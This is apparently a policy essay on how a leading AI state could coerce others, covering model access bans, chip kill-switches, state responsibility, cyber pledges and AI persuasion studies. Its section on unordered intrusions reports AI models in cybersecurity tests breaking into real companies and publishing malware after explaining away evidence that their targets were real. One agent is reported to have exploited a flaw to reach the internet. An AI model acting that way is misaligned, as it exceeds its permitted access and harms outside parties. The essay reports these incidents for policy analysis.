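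Suppose state A promised not to use its lead in AI to coerce other states. A would break that promise if it refused licences for state B's half-built data centre because B had joined a rival, but probably not if it expelled B from a discussion group for the same reason. Refusing the licences would also make later coercion easier, since it would discourage B from keeping a second supplier.

### Taking it away

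On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched a model called Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and the more restricted Mythos 5. The ban covered allied countries' cyber defenders and foreign employees of American companies, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). To ensure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It said the order cited national security without giving specifics, according to BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*.

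The EU's cybersecurity agency was among those that lost access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) pointed out that the EU had to negotiate with the American government, not with the company that made the models. On 25 June, while most restrictions were still in place, the EU signed the Pax Silica declaration (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The next day Washington allowed a limited release of Mythos 5, and it lifted the remaining restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them.

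There is no public evidence that the EU signed to get the models back, though the timing might suggest it. The United States made no known demand in return for access. Without a demand, this was not coercion, and a pledge against coercion would not have covered it. Europeans still seem to have worried about a demand. A week after the signing, a Commission spokesman said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

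Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "overreliance on certain models" and said that having only one option is never a good idea, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The damage was small because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations could have built anything essential on it. The same order three years after a launch could stop hospitals from working, even if A had acted only for safety and wanted nothing in return. B therefore needs A to promise notice as well as good motives. A would reasonably want an exception for emergencies, such as a newly discovered way to make the model help with bioweapons, but would then have to explain why an emergency abroad was not also one at home.

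Washington's purpose was much clearer in March 2025. Days after Donald Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, quarrelled at the White House, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine and suspended the country's access to satellite images that the American company Maxar provided through a government programme. Trump's envoy Keith Kellogg compared the pause to hitting a mule on the nose with a plank to get its attention. The United States agreed to end the pause on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. A state can normally stop giving aid, including intelligence, but Ukraine was relying on this intelligence during a war, and whether to accept a ceasefire was Ukraine's decision.

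### Switching off what B owns

If B has bought chips and installed them in its own building, the baseline is that they keep working. Disabling them is closer to sabotage than to refusing to trade, so a pledge about conduct should cover it whether or not A demands anything from B.

Manufacturers can already do this to other machines. CNN reported that in 2022 Russian troops took farm equipment worth about $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and found that someone had locked it remotely. Few people would object to that, and A could fairly keep the right to disable chips that smugglers had stolen. B might also agree to a lock when it buys the chips, for example as part of an arms control deal. But a contract that let A use the lock whenever it saw a threat to its national security would be dangerous, because B could then use the chips only as long as A approved.

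A can also disable B's systems gradually by ending security updates. The systems keep running but become less safe every month. A pledge that prohibited only "disabling" would not clearly cover this.

Published models are harder to withhold than chips. Kazakhstan's two flagship Kazakh-language models are built on weights that the American company Meta published. Meta could stop releasing new versions, but it has no practical way to take back the copies Kazakhstan already has. Kazakhstan still needs chips to run them.

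### How sharing benefits creates dependence

A leading state that wanted to reassure others might offer them a share of what AI produces. China and the United States both describe their programmes in roughly these terms. China has promised developing countries training places and an AI weather-warning system. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, says the group aims to "outcompete coercive systems without becoming them", according to New India Abroad. Helberg also said that AI raises the question of "who will be forced to depend" on those who control its foundations. That question also applies to Pax Silica's own members.

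A gift can make B as reliant on A as cheap AI services can. If A's weather warnings are better than B's own forecasts, B's government will probably let its forecasting office run down. If the warning system runs on A's computers, A can stop the warnings just before the cyclone season. Even if A made the offer sincerely, a later government of A can use B's dependence.

A gains less power over B if it hands over the model and trains B's forecasters to run and repair it, because B can then carry on without A. B would stay dependent if A provided only the finished forecasts. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference in July that no country should remain only a consumer of AI, a goal recipients ought to share.

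The safest way to share a dangerous model also creates the most dependence. If A worries about bioweapons, it will want to keep the model on its own servers, monitor how people use it and cut off anyone who misuses it. Each of these precautions also helps A coerce B. But if A gave B a copy to keep permanently, B's worst customers could keep it permanently too. This dependence is a serious problem for any deal that offers benefits in exchange for non-proliferation, such as the one Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested, because A could later withdraw the access it gave in return.

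A could solve this without giving everything away. It could hand over weather and medical models outright and keep control of only the few that could help someone build a weapon. For those, it could agree to a short list of reasons for cutting off a user and let someone outside its government check that one applied. B would still depend on A, but A could no longer threaten to cut B off over a tax or a vote without openly breaking the agreement.

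### When a company holds the switch

Private companies run most of the leading models and data centres, so A might say that a cut-off was a company's business decision. The law of state responsibility covers when a company's act counts as its government's act. The usual starting point is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts treat many of these articles as existing law, although they are not a treaty.

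Under Article 5, a company's act counts as the state's if the law has given the company some governmental authority and the company is using that authority when it acts. A private firm that runs a prison is a standard example. Choosing customers for an AI model is not governmental merely because the model matters to national security. But if A's law let a company decide which foreign states could import chips, the company's refusals would count as A's acts.

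Article 8 covers a company that acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice has interpreted control strictly. In the Nicaragua case, it found that the United States had paid, armed and trained the rebels. It still did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because the evidence did not show that the United States had controlled the operations in which they happened. By the same reasoning, A would not be responsible for every decision of an AI company just because it was the company's biggest customer.

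A state can also become responsible for an act after it happens. Article 11 applies if the state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own, but not if it only praises it. Iran adopted the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by militants when Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and said the hostages would stay until Iran's demands were met. The Court held in 1980 that the occupation had become an act of the Iranian state.

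B often won't need these articles. A formal government order, like the one the United States issued in June 2026, is itself an act of the state, whether or not the company's obedience is one too. The articles matter most when the government gives its instructions quietly. They establish only who acted, so B must still show that the act broke an obligation. If A was otherwise free to stop selling, B needs a pledge or treaty to have a legal claim, even if it can prove that the company was following orders.

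The UN General Assembly tried to go further in its December 1981 declaration on intervention (36/103). Developing countries had good reason to worry about foreign companies, since in 1970 the American telecommunications company ITT had offered the CIA money to help keep Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile. The declaration sets out a state's duty to "prevent the use of transnational and multinational corporations under its jurisdiction and control" as instruments of political pressure or coercion. This duty is much broader than a duty not to give instructions, because A could break it by doing nothing.

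But the declaration is weak support for B. It is not binding, and although it passed by 120 votes to 22 with 6 abstentions, the United States and most other Western countries voted against it. Its wording also gives A two possible arguments. It covers only pressure "in violation of the Charter", so A could say that lawful commercial decisions do not count. It also forbids the *use* of companies as instruments, which may not describe a company that acts on its own opinions.

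### The United Nations vote

Suppose B's hospitals and tax office run on models from A's largest AI company. A's government tells the company to end B's access in 30 days unless B changes its position on an upcoming UN vote.

The United States set a precedent with foreign aid. In November 1990 Yemen voted in the UN Security Council against authorising force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. An American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that it was the most expensive "no" vote he would ever cast, and the United States soon cut aid worth about $70 million. That aid was a gift Yemen had no right to, whereas B would lose a service that it pays for and has organised its hospitals around.

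A is threatening B, because the service would otherwise continue, and the threat concerns B's vote, which is B's own decision. The government gave the instruction, so the company's denials would not help A. A broke a pledge not to use AI to coerce others when it made the threat. The timing matters because B may well give in, and the company would then never cut off the service. In that case, the successful threat would not breach a pledge that forbade only the cut-off. Whether A also broke general international law is less certain, given how much economic pressure the Court tolerated in the Nicaragua case.

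The 30-day notice period matters as much as the demand. Suppose B needs 200 days to move to another supplier and loses $1 million for each day without service. With 30 days' notice it would lose $170 million, so it will change its vote unless the vote is worth more than that. With the 90 days that the November rule allows existing data centres, the loss falls to $110 million. With 200 days, B loses only the cost of moving, and the threat is much weaker whatever A's motives are.

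If the company acts alone, the result depends on what the government did before and after.

| What happens | Is it A's act in law? | Does it break a pledge about A's conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| The company cuts B off because B has not paid | No | No |
| The chief executive dislikes B's position and demands that it change its vote | No | Only if A promised to prevent such pressure |
| A minister privately warns the company that it will lose contracts unless it cuts B off | Yes, if the warning amounted to directing the company | Yes, but B may never be able to prove it |
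| The company acts alone, and a minister says B deserved it | Probably not | Probably not |
| The company acts alone, and A then forbids it to restore service until B changes its vote | Yes, from the time of the order | Yes |

Real cases can be harder to classify. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued, saying neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and Microsoft soon restored the services. No government is known to have told Microsoft to act, but Microsoft probably would not have suspended the services without the sanctions. A could get the same effect by making companies nervous about serving B, without giving an instruction that B could cite.

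B would be better protected if A promised to make its AI companies give foreign hospitals and public services a minimum period of notice before cutting them off for any reason other than non-payment or a short list of emergencies. A may object that it does not run its companies and cannot force them to serve people. Governments do find it easier to stop a sale than to compel one, but they routinely forbid electricity companies to disconnect customers without warning. A state that can make a company cut off foreigners overnight would also have trouble arguing that it cannot make the same company give notice.

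## Cyber operations

If state A's AI is good at breaking into computers, A can gain power over state B by reading its cabinet papers or turning off its electricity, even if A has never supplied B with chips, models or anything else. Governments already break into one another's systems all the time and tolerate much of it, so a pledge would have to say which intrusions it forbids.

### What states may already do

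The most detailed guide to the law is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which international lawyers wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. It is not a treaty, and the lawyers disagreed on several important points. In 2015, government experts at the UN wrote a shorter text that lists 11 norms. In the UN's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states reaffirmed these norms and again called them voluntary and non-binding.

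| Operation | Is it unlawful? | Is it against the UN norms? | How states treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, such as reading a ministry's email | Not in itself | No | They tolerate it, and most do it |
| Theft for commercial gain | Usually not, unless the state has promised not to | No | Some prosecute the hackers or impose sanctions |
| Planting access for later use | Disputed | Not clearly | They denounce it when they find it |
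| Disruption, such as stopping a tax office's computers | Yes, if sovereignty is a rule; otherwise only if it is coercive | Yes, if it affects critical infrastructure | They protest and sometimes impose sanctions |
| Destruction, such as wrecking a power station | Yes, and it may be a use of force | Yes, if it affects critical infrastructure | They may retaliate, perhaps with weapons |

The Tallinn experts thought that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, though a state's methods might. UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) recounts that UN experts drew attention to computer-based intelligence operations in 2010. The 2015 norms still did not include a call for states to stop spying, presumably because most governments capable of spying do it.

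Whether an operation between spying and sabotage breaks international law depends on whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can break or only a principle behind other rules. Britain says it is only a principle. It accepts the ban on coercive intervention, but in 2018 its attorney general said he was not persuaded that any further rule forbade lesser intrusions. France and Germany say that sovereignty is a rule. The African Union went further in 2024, saying that a state breaks the rule by entering another's systems without permission, however little harm follows. The Tallinn Manual also treats sovereignty as a rule, but its experts could agree on a violation only where an operation caused physical damage, stopped equipment from working or interfered with the work of government.

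Suppose state A hacks into the computer system of state B's tax office and shuts it down for six hours. The African Union would say A broke international law when it entered the system. The Tallinn experts would say A broke it when the system stopped working. Britain would say A broke it only if A was trying to force a decision that was B's to make.

Diplomacy has not settled this disagreement. The UN General Assembly endorsed the working group's report without a vote on 1 December 2025, according to its *Open-ended Working Group on Security* (2025). A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, then held its first full session in July 2026. Estonia's delegate said that more than 100 states had by then published legal positions, alone or through a regional body, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). New Zealand's delegate said that states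 still had no settled view of when an operation becomes coercive. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the forum's first thematic meetings for 7 to 11 December.

Small states have the most at stake. Kiribati, with 120,000 people, told the July session that it could not deter or respond to a cyberattack and that international law was its only defence. Its three delegates were responsible for the country's cybersecurity policy, incident response and legal work.

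Under the norm closest to a ban on domination, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public. But the norm applies only to activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a state that considers its operation lawful can also claim to respect the norm. According to the United Nations' transcript of an earlier meeting, Iran accused the United States and Israel of more than 100 cyberattacks a day during their military campaign in February. The American delegate later told the Iranian delegate, "I'm glad you noticed the cyber domain is changing." The American also said that states should not conduct "malicious" activity against critical infrastructure, but did not address Iran's figure.

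### The US–China pledge of 2015

Since international law had no clear rule against commercial theft, the United States asked China for a promise. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant had traced years of theft from companies to a unit of the Chinese army. China called the accusation unfounded. A few months later, Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance gave it a better answer, that the United States hacked too.

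The United States government replied that spying for national security was normal, while stealing to benefit companies was not. It kept to this distinction even when it was the victim. In 2015 American officials discovered that hackers had taken personnel records on more than 20 million people from a government agency. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect but said that the United States would have done the same if it could.

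The United States charged five Chinese officers with commercial espionage in May 2014, and by September 2015 it was preparing sanctions. President Obama called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. Days later, he and Xi Jinping pledged that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (Conventus Law, 2015).

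The pledge was political, and its text was one item in a White House fact sheet, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). The two countries also agreed to answer each other's requests for help promptly and to cooperate in reducing malicious activity from their own territory, according to Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side answered. Even if the reviews found that China answered requests, they would not show that its hackers had stopped.

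The best public evidence on the hackers is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant. FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It counted 262 network break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. It saw more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015, and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*.

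The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributed it to Xi's military and political reforms, the public exposure of Chinese hacking and pressure from the American government, and did not name the pledge as a cause. Xi had been centralising the army's cyber units and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends, which may have stopped some hackers from working for private clients. MIT Technology Review reported that some in the Obama administration saw the decline as proof that their approach had worked. The effects of the pledge and the American pressure are hard to separate, because the United States was preparing sanctions against China when China made the pledge.

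The fall may also look larger than it was. Mandiant had found that the typical intrusion discovered in 2015 had gone unnoticed for 146 days, so many victims of a break-in in May 2016 would not have known about it when FireEye published its report that June. Some hackers had also become harder to detect. One group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them, and some of the new tools included ways to avoid detection. FireEye still saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan in the nine months after the pledge.

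In 2018 the US trade representative found that Chinese theft had continued, and in November reported that it was growing. In December American prosecutors charged two men whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, and the United States and Britain said that China had broken its promises. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of making up the facts and said the government had never taken part in stealing commercial secrets or supported anyone who did.

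### What the narrow wording settled

When Belarus complained about sanctions, the United States answered that the Budapest Memorandum allowed them. China, by contrast, denied that there had been any commercial theft, rather than arguing that the 2015 pledge allowed it. Because the pledge was worded narrowly, both governments agreed, at least in public, on what counted as wrong, and were left to argue about evidence. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, adopted nearly the same wording in November 2015.

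China never admitted an intrusion, but if it had, it could still have disputed whether the purpose clause applied. FireEye observed one group collecting data on an American technology company's navigation software, apparently to steal the software, which can have both military and commercial uses. FireEye conceded that it often could not classify a theft without knowing what the thieves did with the data. The purpose is even harder to determine when a state-owned company makes both fighter jets and airliners, because it may use the same stolen file for both.

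The clause also implied that other theft was acceptable. If A copied B's most advanced AI model to learn how to defeat B's defences, its purpose would be military rather than commercial, so a pledge worded like the one of 2015 would not cover it. That theft would help A dominate B more than stealing a few trade secrets would.

### Spying with fewer people

In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported. Anthropic blamed a group backed by the Chinese state and estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work.

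If AI does all but a tenth of the work, the same staff can run ten times as many operations. An agency with 500 hackers who can each watch two foreign networks covers 1,000 networks, and with AI it could cover 10,000. States have put up with espionage partly because no agency had enough people to spy on everyone at once and read everything it stole. If A could read all the email of B's ministers and have a summary ready before each negotiation, it would know the worst deal that B would accept.

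A is very unlikely to promise to stop spying, and B would probably not believe it if it did. A could more realistically promise not to use stolen secrets to blackmail B's officials. That would let A keep the advantage spying gives it in negotiations, but would protect the officials' freedom to say no. AI also helps defenders find intruders, as the Dutch delegate told the UN in July. B benefits only if it can get good models, and A may control its access to them.

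### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In 2026 AI models broke into real companies although nobody had told them to attack anything real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its models had to break into fictional targets. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. One model got into a real company's database. Another published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed within about an hour. A third broke into a company's systems but stopped when it recognised they were real.

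Anthropic at first said that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case and revised this explanation. Anthropic now thought that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their task recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals of their own or had tried to hide what they did.

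Meta's model Muse Spark broke into another company after a similar error by Irregular, according to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Willison (2026) noted that Google confirmed its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular. OpenAI's agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw rather than through such an error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

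No government is known to have ordered any of these intrusions, so in law they would not normally count as acts of a state. But a state may be responsible for what happens in a test it runs itself. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for its own agencies even when they exceed their instructions, and intent is not generally required. If the model had shut down a foreign hospital, Britain might well have been responsible, even if no British official had intended it.

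Whether an accident like that would break the pledge depends on the wording. A promise not to use AI to control other states concerns what A is trying to do, so an accident would not break it. But if accidents never count, A has an excuse for deliberate attacks. In its *EU Statement* (2026), the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) complained that governments use non-state hackers so that they can deny responsibility. A could similarly deny responsibility by saying that a model had escaped from a test.

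The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in its first case. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The Court could not establish who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible anyway, because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. B could ask A to accept a similar duty, which A could break even if B cannot prove that anyone gave an order. South Africa told the UN in July that a state must take reasonable steps once it learns of harmful activity from its territory. Israel, among others, doubts that this is binding law for cyber operations, so the pledge should state the duty explicitly.

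Suppose A promised to tell B within three days of finding that an AI system had broken into a network on B's territory. Anthropic would have met that deadline, since it found its first three cases on a Friday and began contacting the companies the following Monday. But the earliest of those intrusions happened in April, and a fourth, from January, went unnoticed until August. The two companies Anthropic first reached had not noticed anything. A duty to report therefore does little without duties to keep AI tests sealed off and to check for escapes.

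If the duty were so strict that every report counted as an admission of breach, A would have a good reason not to look for these cases. Anthropic looked for them on its own initiative and published them. It would be better to forgive an accident that A reports promptly and helps to repair, and to treat concealment as the breach. After the Chernobyl disaster, states agreed on a treaty that requires them to give prompt notice of nuclear accidents that might affect other countries, but does not make the accident itself a violation. Forgiveness should still have limits. If A's models kept escaping into B's power companies and nobody else's, B would be right to stop treating the escapes as accidents.

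### Dormant access in the power grid

Suppose B's engineers find hidden access to the systems that control B's power grid and trace it to A, which has never used the access or asked B for anything.

Governments have been accused of secretly preparing to disrupt each other's infrastructure. In February 2024, American and allied agencies said that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had gained access to American infrastructure so that it could disrupt services in a crisis, and that it had been inside some networks for at least five years. China denied it. In 2019, The New York Times reported that the United States had placed potentially crippling code in Russia's power grid. President Trump denied the report.

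The coercion test does not cover B's case, because A has not tried to change any of B's decisions and has made no demand to compare with a baseline. The UN norm on critical infrastructure doesn't clearly apply either, because the power has stayed on. On the African Union's view, A broke the law by getting into B's systems. France might agree, but Britain probably would not. A could also say that it was only spying.

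On the position reading, A was in breach as soon as the access worked, even though nobody in B knew about it. A could cut off B's electricity whenever it liked, and B could not stop it. In the model of economic pressure described earlier, the access raises *L*, the most that A could extract with a threat, even though B has bought nothing from A. B cannot lower this *L* by finding a second supplier.

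Even if B finds the access and closes it, B has reason to suspect that there are other points of access, and it may start giving way to A on that suspicion alone. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had made indirect remarks about the infrastructure hacking at a private meeting, which the Americans present took as an admission and a warning over Taiwan. If the Americans were right, the officials turned dormant access into a threat with a few ambiguous words.

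But under the position reading, A could break the pledge without planting anything. If A's AI could break into B's grid in an afternoon, A would have almost the same power over B, so the pledge would in effect forbid A to be good at hacking. B would do better with a rule about acts, one that forbids A to enter, or keep access to, the systems that run B's power, water and hospitals. This rule avoids the main weakness of the 2015 pledge because it depends on which systems A enters, not on why. A's purpose matters less here because access to a power grid's controls is useful mainly for turning off the power or preparing to, whereas stolen navigation software has many uses.

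A's generals would object that they may need to attack an enemy's electricity supply in a war and cannot wait until it starts to prepare. They might add that two rivals with access to each other's grids will both be more careful. This second argument has some force between A and a rival of similar strength, though planted access could also be triggered by mistake. It does not apply to a country like Kiribati, which cannot threaten A's grid in return. A could therefore accept the rule towards weaker states without changing its war plans against its main rival. A and that rival would need a separate agreement to remove their access to each other's grids, and each would have to trust that the other had done so.

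## Influence on information and public opinion

State A could also get its way by changing what people in state B think, without making threats, withholding anything or hacking. Suppose B is about to vote on a treaty that A wants. A's ministers give interviews to B's newspapers, and A's state broadcaster runs documentaries about the treaty's benefits. Governments do this constantly, and a pledge that forbade it would forbid much of diplomacy. But if A also ran ten thousand fake accounts in the names of B's citizens, most people would say that was unacceptable.

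### Where that line might be

One possible place to draw the line is between open and covert influence. In a paper for the European Parliament, EEAS (2021) distinguished organisations with public links to a government from proxies that it finances and controls in secret. Secrecy matters because people discount what an interested party tells them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. Merely labelling a message as AI-generated has not had that effect. It is apparently more important for B's citizens to know whose side a speaker is on than to know that it is a machine.

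Another possible test is whether the statements A spreads are false. A 1936 treaty on radio obliged its members to stop broadcasts that would harm international understanding through statements they knew, or should have known, were false. Germany, Italy and Japan never joined. Under such a test, someone would have to decide what is true, and A could still mislead B's voters with accurate stories, for example by having fake accounts spread every report of a crime by immigrants.

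Some governments give elections special protection. In 2018 Britain's attorney general said that a state manipulating another's electoral system to change the result would be an example of unlawful intervention. That covers changing the votes, but not necessarily changing voters' minds. It also would not protect B if B's parliament were deciding on the treaty.

The European Union combines several of these ideas in its concept of foreign information manipulation and interference. EEAS's *The threat landscape* defines this as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that harms or could harm values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and the actor may be a state, a non-state group or a proxy. EU DisinfoLab (2023), a Brussels research organisation, points out that this definition moves attention from content to behaviour. Officials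 can therefore object to fake accounts without first ruling on whether the story they spread is true.

The concept is useful for finding campaigns. The EU's diplomatic service detected 540 incidents in 2025, according to China Observers' *Europe's Awakening to the FIMI Challenge*. It is less useful as a test of breach, because "manipulative" is undefined and almost any political activity could affect somebody's values. The definition also describes the conduct as "mostly non-illegal", so B usually has no legal complaint. A pledge could forbid conduct that the law allows, but it would have to define that conduct more exactly.

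### Why persuasion is not coercion

The legal test for unlawful intervention requires coercion, and persuasion fits that test badly. If state A threatens state B, it makes one of B's options worse, but if A persuades B's voters that a treaty is good for them, their options stay the same and they choose the one they now prefer. A has made no demand that B could refuse, and B has suffered no loss that could be measured against a baseline.

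Some lawyers would therefore extend the test, for example to count deception. If A spreads a forged document saying that the treaty abolishes pensions, and B's citizens reject the treaty because of it, they have not had a chance to decide on its actual terms. Philip Pettit's theory of domination supports this proposal, since he counts misrepresenting an option as interfering with a choice.

Another proposal is to count control as a form of coercion. Marko Milanovic distinguishes coercion by extortion, which works through a threat, from coercion by control, which deprives the victim of the choice. Hacking B's vote-counting machines would be coercion by control. Nicholas Tsagourias extends the idea of control to the process by which a people forms its will, so a large enough campaign of manipulation could also count.

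The main objection is that these extensions would also outlaw foreign broadcasting and criticism of governments. The UN General Assembly's 1981 declaration on intervention already includes a duty to abstain from "hostile propaganda" meant to interfere in another state's affairs. A government that jails journalists will apply that label to a foreign report on the jailing. It will also call the report deceptive and, if protests follow, say that foreigners have taken control of its people's will. "Control" also seems to depend on success, so a documentary's legality might depend on whether it changed an election.

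Limiting the rule to covert conduct by a state answers most of this objection. Jens David Ohlin, who has written about Russia's interference in the 2016 American election, thinks the wrong lies in outsiders posing as insiders in a people's debate about its own future. On that view, A may argue for the treaty as loudly as it likes, as long as it does so in its own name.

This rule would prohibit some arrangements that benefit the audience. Radio Free Europe broadcast to the Soviet bloc from 1950 as a supposedly private American station, while the CIA secretly paid for it. Many listeners valued it because their own media lied to them. The secret funding would have failed the covert test, but the station could still have broadcast with open funding. It did so after the secret came out and Congress began paying for it openly.

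### What the persuasion experiments found

AI matters here because conversation persuades people better than leaflets do, and until recently each conversation needed a person. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, December 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their later ratings with those of people who had no persuasive chat.

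The average version moved people by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed.

The models persuaded people mostly with facts, or with claims that sounded like facts. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models just told to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, less than the 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o. Those versions differed in their post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. With extra training for persuasion, a small open model did about as well as the older version of GPT-4o. A much weaker state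 could run that small model too, so A's lead in AI may give it less of an advantage in persuasion than in hacking.

Choices that made models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. Under the most persuasive instructions, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under others. But the falsehoods were probably a by-product, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. A pledge that bans only lies would therefore be weak, since A could keep most of its persuasive power while telling the truth.

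Hause Lin and colleagues tested voters during real campaigns, in a study *Nature* published the same month. They had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, while political advertising usually shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports larger effects among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before their 2025 elections, and the largest among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic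 drugs. People know less about a ballot measure than about Donald Trump, and a treaty is probably more like the ballot measure in this respect.

A month later, about a third of the effect remained in Lin's American experiment, and 36% to 42% remained in the British one.

In the newest work, AI looks more persuasive but its effects look shorter-lived. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set models against elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and could win up to £1,000. The models still beat the debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as people do, the models lost their advantage over a coached group of the same debaters, so the advantage came from the volume of claims. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later,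 the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the debaters and other humans was no longer detectable.

The effects extend beyond attitudes to some actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions (2026)* reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, and in the contest with human persuaders, a model raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

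### From a chat to a campaign

None of these experiments tested a campaign by a foreign state, and the researchers did not observe how anyone voted. The participants had signed up for a study, and in Lin's experiments they knew that the model would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). A state would have to find B's voters and hold their attention for several minutes while other people argued the opposite.

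Reach can matter more than skill. Suppose ten million people vote in B's referendum on the treaty. A's agents draw 200,000 of them into long chats, and one in ten, or 20,000, changes sides. Now suppose five million voters ask their usual assistant about the treaty, and a slight lean in its answers makes one in a hundred, or 50,000, change sides. Each switch moves the margin by two votes, so the agents move it by 40,000 and the assistant by 100,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why B might worry more about an assistant that people already trust than about a highly persuasive agent that must first draw them into a conversation. It is also less reassuring that the effect fades if people use the assistant again the next day, though nobody has shown that small effects add up.

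Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem, which is that a supplier can tilt a debate by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if both sides can use the best models. If B's campaigners for and against the treaty all rely on A's models, equal access to those models does not make the contest fair.

### Do models take their makers' side?

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. The ratings varied with the language and the region where the model was made. Chinese models, for example, gave especially unfavourable ratings to people known for criticising China. The researchers doubt that a neutral position exists, which is a problem for any pledge that requires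 neutral models.

*Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to B's situation. Chupilkin asked four models to score two technical policies, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents, and changed only the name of the power that supported them. GPT-5's scores averaged 80.5 with the United States as the supporter and 66.6 with China. Google's Gemini averaged 85.0 and 49.9. The Chinese model DeepSeek scored the two about equally until Chupilkin asked it to justify its scores, after which it averaged 74.8 for American-backed policies and 61.5 for Chinese-backed ones. He ran each combination only ten times, and a supporter's identity can be a fair reason for doubt, but DeepSeek's lower scores for Chinese-backed policies don't fit a bias toward its maker's side.

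*PowerBench (2026)* similarly found that 24 models took sides when a user from one geopolitical camp asked for help shifting power away from the other, but American and Chinese models favoured the same side. B therefore cannot assume that A caused a model's lean towards A, because a model built by A's rival might have the same lean.

### How a model comes to lean

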